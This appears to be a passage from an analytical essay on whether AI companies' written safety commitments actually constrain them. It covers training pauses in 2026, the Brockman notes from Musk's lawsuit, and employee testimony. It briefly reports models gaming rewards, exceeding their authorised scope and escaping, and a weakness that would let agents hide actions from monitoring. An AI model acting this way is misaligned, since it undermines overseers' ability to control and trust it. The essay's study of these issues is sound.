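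On September 28, while that halt was still in force, news broke that OpenAI had stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it had just begun to release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that internal tests had shown the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

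Withholding a finished model is a larger sacrifice than postponing part of its training, because the company has already paid for the work and could start selling the result. OpenAI still had Astra to sell, which limited the loss. The researchers' objections resemble what the constraint hypothesis predicts, but it is unclear from the reports whether anyone cited the Preparedness Framework. They might equally have argued that an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product. Customers who give such a model access to their files or bank accounts would soon discover the fault.

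### Anthropic's suspensions

On August 14, Anthropic published a risk report and said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. The company was probably in the middle of a partial suspension of training and evaluations at the time, or had only just ended one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, says the company had stopped using higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks, suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of those models, and briefly suspended its own.

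The statements are compatible, since halting some environments does not halt a model. By August 31 Anthropic had resumed most reinforcement learning and the evaluations, but some environments were still paused pending manual review or better monitoring. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an outside commentary, describes Anthropic's pause as smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause. Anthropic's August 31 post attributes the pause to the incidents and the company's own alignment failures, and does not cite a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

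Anthropic's earlier measures are more interesting because it took them before the public had heard of any incident. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks. That month it also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

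The April measures are the kind of unobserved sacrifice that the constraint hypothesis predicts, although outsiders know of them only because Anthropic described them later, when defending its record. But the measures were not tied to a commitment. Anthropic said it acted because Mythos had become worth stealing and because its use of agents was growing faster than its defences. A company that sought only profit would also protect its most valuable asset, and would not want a model that cheats on its tasks.

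The investment did not prevent the incidents. Anthropic admitted that its security campaign had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. In September it added that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

### The delay that no rule required

Anthropic's largest sacrifice was delaying the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on November 30, and the company would extend it if it was still dissatisfied with its progress on safety by January. In an essay passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its model weights.

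Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News, and Amodei described the resulting delays as costly. The company was moving technical staff to safety work and planned to wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for research on future models. The release to government security teams a day later was consistent with the pause, since only vetted customers could use that model.

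After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks without progress would mean losing as much improvement as twelve weeks would have the year before. The real loss from a training pause is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

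The Responsible Scaling Policy in force in July did not require this delay, and Amodei did not claim that Anthropic was in either of the two situations in which it still promises to delay. Anthropic's most visible sacrifice of training time came nine months after it withdrew the promise that might have required it. Supporters of the revision can point out that the company slowed down without a rigid rule, but that means the delay is not evidence that written rules constrain companies, since it came from a new standard that Anthropic set for itself and can relax.

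Public pressure had grown by November, and since September Amodei had been calling for the industry to slow down. It would have been awkward for him to ask this of others while his own company trained at full speed. Elster calls this pressure to act consistently with one's public principles the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", and sincere speakers can feel it too. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion, so it could afford to wait, and better protection for its model weights also served its shareholders.

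OpenAI's troubles also reduced the competitive disadvantage of waiting. A company that pauses alone loses ground, but by November OpenAI, the main competitor, had halted training twice and shelved a release. One company's lapse can release the others from their commitments, and the same interdependence can also encourage pauses. If each company pauses partly because another has, the first pause has an effect beyond the weeks of training lost, although the company that goes first still risks that nobody follows.

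### Letting evaluators in

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Amodei presented his November essay as the second part of the September one, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In it, he said such evaluators should have "employee-like access", and he wanted the law to require it.

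By the autumn, outsiders had begun to see more of how AI companies worked. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's data and also interviewed its staff. In October, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a pilot review of OpenAI. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

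Letting reviewers publish embarrassing results is evidence against the show hypothesis. But the pilot took place earlier in 2026 and may have begun before Altman's pledge, in which case the pledge did not cause it. The pilot was also a single review, whereas an evaluator who works at a company every day can learn what staff knew when they made a decision, provided the company cannot remove her for writing it down. If the companies can end the arrangement at will, the evaluators will have some of the same reasons to please them as the auditors had in Moore and colleagues' experiment.

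### How strongly each decision supports constraint

The ratings below reflect whether a written commitment changed the decision, not whether the decision was sincere or achieved anything. The refusal of the Pentagon's terms rates fairly high because the limits were already in force and the risk was serious. The treatment of Astra also rates fairly high because OpenAI tied specific restrictions to a threshold it had published.

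| Decision | Commitment cited | Cost | Other sufficient causes | Support for constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic refuses two military uses, February 2026 | Limits in its existing government terms | $200 million contract and other defence work; risk of far more | Leaders' convictions; reputation with staff and the public | Moderate |
| OpenAI accepts military work with limits, 2026 | Its own principles, published in July | None known | The department's willingness to accept the limits | Weak |
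| Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledges, February 2025 | None; it withdrew the commitment | Criticism | Demand for military AI; weaker staff opposition | Counts against lasting constraint |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, August 2026 | Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework | Suspended research; heavy monitoring | Protecting its own systems; federal review | Moderate; the best case for a safety framework |
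| OpenAI halts some training for two weeks and its largest run until August 28 | A general promise to act if capabilities outran safety | Delays to its latest models | The Hugging Face breach; staff departures | Weak |
| OpenAI halts training for 11 days, September 2026 | None known | Delays to its most capable models | A further escape; legal liability | Very weak |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None known | A planned release | An unreliable product; liability; researchers' objections | Weak |
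| Anthropic freezes training environments and moves 150 engineers, from April 2026 | None | A month without changes to environments; delayed features | Protecting model weights; better products | Weak, though no outsiders were watching |
| Anthropic suspends evaluations and some training environments, summer 2026 | None | Several weeks of partial disruption | The incidents it had disclosed | Very weak |
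| Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks, November 2026 | A new internal standard, not an existing rule | Substantial by its own account | Leaders' convictions; public pressure; fresh capital; rivals' delays | Weak for written rules |

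## Private records and testimony about what insiders believed

Leaders' convictions may explain several of the 2026 decisions better than any written rule. Outsiders usually know those convictions only from public statements, which leaders would make whether or not they meant them. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced better evidence, because his lawyers obtained emails and private notes that the founders wrote years before the trial.

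### Greg Brockman's notes

In 2017 OpenAI's founders grew increasingly worried that building AGI would take more money than donors would give. They discussed adding a for-profit company, and Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. On September 20 Musk told the others to commit to the nonprofit or lose his funding. Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman, another founder and now OpenAI's president, said through an employee of Musk's that he also wanted to continue with the nonprofit.

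Brockman was also keeping private notes. The most reliable text of them is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". On November 6, after talking to fellow founder Ilya Sutskever, he concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation.

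He also wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and did not want to say it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He predicted that Musk would "correctly" complain that they had been dishonest about still wanting a for-profit without him, and wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

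Some press versions of Brockman's diary entry change its meaning. The Next Web's *Brockman's diary called it a lie. Now a jury will hear it* quotes him as writing "I cannot believe that we committed to non-profit", which turns a refusal to make a promise into regret at having made one. Fortune (2026) inserts "He" as the subject, as if Brockman were writing about someone else.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts and argues that the context changes their meaning. It says Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever in October to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a time and signing a no-poaching agreement, and that in November they were still deciding whether to accept. The line after the one about a lie begins "statement must be, right now we have these concerns", and adds that they wanted to see how much money they could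 raise. On this reading, Brockman was working out what he could honestly tell Musk. OpenAI says that he and Sutskever never accepted the terms. According to *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026), Brockman told the jury that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

The context makes the sentence about a lie look better, since someone who avoids a promise because he might break it is taking promises seriously. But it hardly softens Brockman's prediction that Musk would "correctly" call them dishonest, because Brockman was describing something they had not told Musk. OpenAI says Musk knew they preferred a b-corp, which may be true, but Brockman was worried about their wanting one without Musk.

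OpenAI's reply does not address the lines about $1 billion and "making the billions". The September line does not by itself show deceit, because the founders were then openly negotiating with Musk about a for-profit. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted most of the equity.

### Deceit, doubt and changes of mind

A private record can reveal deceit if someone writes down one belief while telling others the opposite. It shows doubt if the writer weighs several options without settling on one. Private records show a sincere change of mind only if they match the person's public statements both before and after the change.

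Brockman's notes contain clear signs of doubt. On November 6, he ranked a suitably controlled b-corp first, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third. According to the notes, Sutskever said his preferences were "not set in stone" and he could be happy in a nonprofit. Altman said he cared most about keeping the other two motivated. The three founders therefore held different positions on the same day, and no statement about what "OpenAI" wanted would have been accurate for all of them.

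If a commitment is only for show, insiders should be expected to discuss it as publicity, and OpenAI's founders sometimes did. In a call in September 2017, Musk said that in moving away from the nonprofit they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". A few months later, Brockman assured him that OpenAI would try its best to stay a nonprofit, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". These remarks show that the founders knew the nonprofit form was useful to them, but they don't prove that either speaker was insincere, since people can value a good reputation and also want to deserve it.

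A later record is harder for OpenAI to explain by context. In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, and one objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". (A charity can lose its tax exemption if it serves private interests.) OpenAI announced a plan of this kind in December 2024. Its tax return for 2022 described its related companies as legally bound to the mission and "unencumbered by profit incentives". That description may have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it, and the restructuring was still only under discussion. But outsiders were relying on the nonprofit's control while Altman was already considering how to remove it.

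Altman might have believed in the nonprofit in 2017 and lost faith in it by 2022, or he might never have cared much about it. The court's order quotes his emails to other people but no private notes like Brockman's, so it is much harder to tell what Altman thought. Executives who have followed this trial will probably write fewer private notes.

Litigation also distorts the evidence. Musk's lawyers left out the line about what the "statement must be", and OpenAI's longer extracts still have gaps. The judge had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk at that stage, so her remark that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" was not a finding. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, so he no longer had to prove intent. The jury decided only that he had sued too late.

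The judge also did not admit a message about Musk's own motives, so the jury never saw it. Mediafax's *Președintele OpenAI dezvăluie că participația sa în companie valorează 30 de miliarde* reports that Musk wrote to Brockman two days before the trial to see whether Brockman would settle. When Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, Musk answered that Brockman and Altman would soon be the most hated men in America.

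### Did the mission require a for-profit?

OpenAI said it created a for-profit because its mission needed far more money than a charity could raise. The records are detailed enough to apply all four tests for telling rationalisation from sound reasoning.

The need for capital and Brockman's question about $1 billion both appear in 2017, so timing does not settle the matter. But people with different interests shared the concern about capital. According to OpenAI, Musk, who said he had supplied 70% of the cash, gave it no chance of success without billions of dollars. Later spending on AI suggests that they were right. The need for capital was therefore probably a sound reason, whatever made it attractive to Brockman.

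OpenAI does worse on whether it kept to its reason, raising capital, when that was inconvenient. If raising capital had been the only aim, the founders would have offered investors the return they required and left the rest to the charity. The 2019 cap on profits was a step in that direction, but according to the court's order, the cap was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive only the returns above it.

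Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, as The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* reports, and that he never gave the nonprofit the $100,000 he had planned to donate. He had invested none of his own money, according to Mediafax. A shortage of capital explains why investors got equity, but not why someone who supplied no capital got so much. OpenAI could answer that it had to compete with Google for staff, which may be a good argument but is a different justification from needing capital.

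The founders also turned down a rival proposal based on the same need for capital, under which Tesla could have been OpenAI's "cash cow". OpenAI says that Musk demanded full control and talked about his children controlling AGI. This is a better answer to the proposal than a claim to have good intentions, because outsiders could check a demand for control against the terms Musk proposed. The refusal also means that the founders did not accept every arrangement that the need for capital seemed to justify. Brockman's September note gives the freedom to choose and the economics as reasons for resisting Musk's earlier terms.

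The last test is whether anyone said in advance what would prove the reason wrong, and the founders came close. Brockman wrote in his notes that they needed no more than $150 million for 2018, and OpenAI says they told Musk that they would eventually have to raise $10 billion. They then spent some months trying to raise money for the nonprofit. If donors had promised $10 billion, the case for a for-profit would have failed. But Musk thought that figure was impossible, and the people raising the money had already written down which outcome they preferred.

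The need for capital was real, but the founders and their successors used it to argue for more than it could justify, including very large personal stakes. This fits Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as they can find reasons for it. The notes also do not rule out that a founder deliberately calculated that a true argument would make him rich.

### What "open" meant at OpenAI

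The name OpenAI suggests a promise to share research, and the founding certificate said the organisation would seek to open source its technology "when applicable". In January 2016, a few weeks after the founding, Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Brockman by email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk first sued it.

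Commercial interest cannot easily explain Sutskever's view, because OpenAI had no product and no investors in January 2016. He worried that someone unscrupulous would use the published science. The email supports OpenAI's claim that it did not invent a safety argument later to cover a business decision. It also suggests that the founders were using open publishing to recruit researchers while expecting the practice to end. About two years later, in its 2018 charter, OpenAI told the public that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

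| Date | Private record | What outsiders could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2016 | Sutskever expects OpenAI to become less open | OpenAI publishes its research |
| March 2018 | Kevin Scott of Microsoft wonders whether OpenAI's big donors know of its commercial plans | The charter, a month later, predicts less publishing |
| July 2019 | A contract gives Microsoft one model exclusively for a year, during which OpenAI cannot open source it | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment |
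| October 2020 | Microsoft executives discuss Musk's complaint about "closed openai" | Microsoft has an exclusive licence to GPT-3 |

By 2019 OpenAI also had a commercial reason for secrecy. According to the court's order, the Microsoft contract kept one model closed for the length of the licence, as a company would do to protect a product. If danger had been the only reason, the restriction would have depended on what the model could do. OpenAI's leaders may have still believed the safety argument, since nothing now required them to ask whether they would have kept a harmless model closed.

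Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, noticed the conflict at the time. He wrote that he could not imagine donors had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". His email is useful because he was writing to colleagues and had no reason to flatter or attack the founders. Microsoft still invested the following year.

Musk's recollection may have changed too. He testified that he donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. The judge thought there was enough evidence to leave that question for trial, but his one-word reply in 2016 is hard to reconcile with the open-source condition. By the time Musk testified, he owned a competitor and was suing for up to $150 billion on the nonprofit's behalf.

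### Anthropic's assurance about the frontier

Several people remember an early assurance from Anthropic that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, meaning the best performance of any released model. The writer Gwern Branwen says he discussed the company's plans with Amodei in late October 2022 and came away thinking that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to move first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said publicly that he had understood the policy in much the same way, but his statement is no longer online.

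Some Anthropic employees dispute that this was a promise. One critic who raised it with several of them at a social event recalls being told that it was never an explicit commitment and had perhaps described the company's priorities at the time. In March 2023 the company published a more limited account. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it, and begun to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. It also said it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which does not rule out such demonstrations.

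Nobody has published an email or contract containing the assurance, so the evidence is mostly people's memories of conversations. Branwen and Moskovitz had little obvious reason to invent the same policy independently, though each could have mistaken a cautious description of current plans for a promise. The policy they describe also resembles an older view of Amodei's. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, he argued at OpenAI for scaling up its language model as fast as possible but not releasing it immediately.

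Anthropic's conduct in 2022 is the best evidence that the view affected a decision. Releasing Claude that summer would have put it on the market months before ChatGPT, so Anthropic may have given up a large commercial advantage by holding it back. Its record in 2023 is weaker evidence. Claude 2 was less capable than OpenAI's GPT-4, as the assurance would require, but Anthropic may have been unable to build anything better. The restraint seems to have ended at about the time Anthropic became able to lead. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said set a new standard, and it has released several frontier models since.

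Anthropic might have had a good reason to change its mind, since other developers were racing regardless of what it did. It could have avoided much of the dispute by announcing the change, as it did when it rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. If employees now sincerely remember the old policy as a temporary priority, that fits the belief hypothesis, but they could also be remembering correctly, if Amodei never promised more. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without notes from 2022.

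In a 2025 message to staff that later leaked, Amodei said he was considering investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although he had written that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and admitted that the hope of future investment could give such investors "some soft power". He planned to see how much money Anthropic could raise without conceding anything, and to "hold firm if they ask". He told staff the drawbacks as well as the benefits, which is some evidence against the hypothesis that the company's commitments are for show. But his plan relied on Anthropic being willing to refuse money later, when it might need it more.

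### What employees think of the risks

Founders' emails reveal little about what other employees believe. An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao described his colleagues in comments on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Kovařík's argument that decent staff do not guarantee a decent company. He guesses that the vast majority do not take the risk of extinction from AGI seriously, and that a majority probably do not really take AGI itself seriously. He adds that many people who do worry refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave, largely for that reason.

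When another commenter asked whether a taboo stopped colleagues from discussing their disagreements, leogao answered that no taboo was needed. He said most people treat a job as a job, and the average Amazon employee does not have strong views on the future of delivery drones. New hires brought habits from Google or Amazon, and OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had worked there. At that rate, people who were there three years earlier make up at most an eighth of the staff, so selection could change the company's prevailing beliefs very quickly.

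If he is right, most employees at OpenAI seldom think about the mission, so they are neither pretending to believe in it nor talking themselves into a comfortable version of it. The three hypotheses would then describe only some of the people there, and self-persuasion would matter mainly among executives and the minority who worry.

Insiders who worry about the technology regularly argue that someone else would build it anyway. Leogao says colleagues "absolutely do argue" that another person would do their job if they refused, and that another company would carry on if OpenAI stopped. These two claims need separate evidence, because an engineer can be right that OpenAI would replace her within a month but wrong about what would happen if the company stopped. Treating them as one claim makes the argument seem stronger than it is.

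He also says that safety research gets much more support if it improves a model or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. Researchers choose their projects accordingly. A company could publish a sincere commitment to long-term safety, employ sincere people to work on it, and still spend most of its safety effort on the behavior of its current products.

These are one employee's impressions, and he called them a guess. People who care about AI risk may notice indifference more than others do and overstate it. Still, he was not trying to defend his employer or take revenge on it, and parts of his account favour the company. He thinks many senior staff no longer work mainly for money, and he knows of only one person whom OpenAI arguably fired for acting on concerns about extinction, in complicated circumstances.

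### Why people left

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on the alignment and superalignment teams. He says he took proposals to people in power and felt ignored. He also says that the first draft of the Preparedness Framework did not specify whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be at the Critical level of risk, and that a senior executive asked whether there might be situations in which staff would want to. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release High or Critical models unless safeguards reduced the risk, and OpenAI adopted one.

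This is direct testimony that employees strengthened a written rule despite some resistance. Saunders says that many or all of those who spoke up have since left. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its work on Astra under a later version of the same framework, which suggests that a written rule can preserve some of people's influence after they leave. This is one reason to put commitments in writing, even when they began as people's convictions.

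Saunders remained dissatisfied because the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers. He also thought OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it was mostly unrealistic. If other employees agreed with him, OpenAI left in its charter a promise that its staff did not expect it to keep.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. Murati now runs a rival company, and Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers. If her account is right, the review was enough of an obstacle that he needed permission to avoid it, which suggests the rule did not exist purely for show.

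Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that safety had taken second place to products, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. His complaint supports the press reports about OpenAI's 20% promise, and unlike their sources, he gave his name. He soon joined Anthropic, which gave him some reason to prefer its approach, though he could equally have joined because he already preferred it.

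People who leave a company differ from those who stay. Someone who gave up a well-paid job has a motive to believe the company was getting worse, and those who stayed have the opposite motive. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance would predict that both groups adjust their beliefs somewhat to fit their choice. Testimony about a particular meeting or a refused request is therefore better evidence than a leaver's general verdict on the company.

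For some time, OpenAI also discouraged departing staff from speaking at all. Saunders describes exit agreements under which people who criticised the company could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars, and says OpenAI kept these secret from current employees. He had intended to leave quietly until he received one. OpenAI withdrew the terms after they became public in 2024. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and addressed this that July, after Habryka wrote about it. So the silence of people who left either company before then is poor evidence that they were content.

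### Letters and surveys

The number of employees who sign a letter depends on what they risk by signing. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, which had the backing of colleagues and a major investor. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, signed a letter calling for a right to warn the public about risks without retaliation. That letter criticised an employer that controlled the signatories' equity, and all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The difference in numbers therefore does not show that almost everyone supported Altman or that almost nobody worried about safety.

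Equity can affect what employees believe as well as what they are willing to sign. Even if leogao is right that senior colleagues no longer work for money, they may still be biased, as the flat-fee agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment were. An engineer who gave away all her shares would still have friends at the company and several years of work to justify.

A confidential survey could avoid some of these problems, but only if most people answered it. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about its work, and 60% of them reply but only 20% of the others do. The researcher receives 120 worried answers and 160 unworried ones, and reports that 43% of the staff are worried when the true figure is 20%. If worried employees instead replied less often than others because they feared that managers would identify them, the survey would understate the share who are worried.
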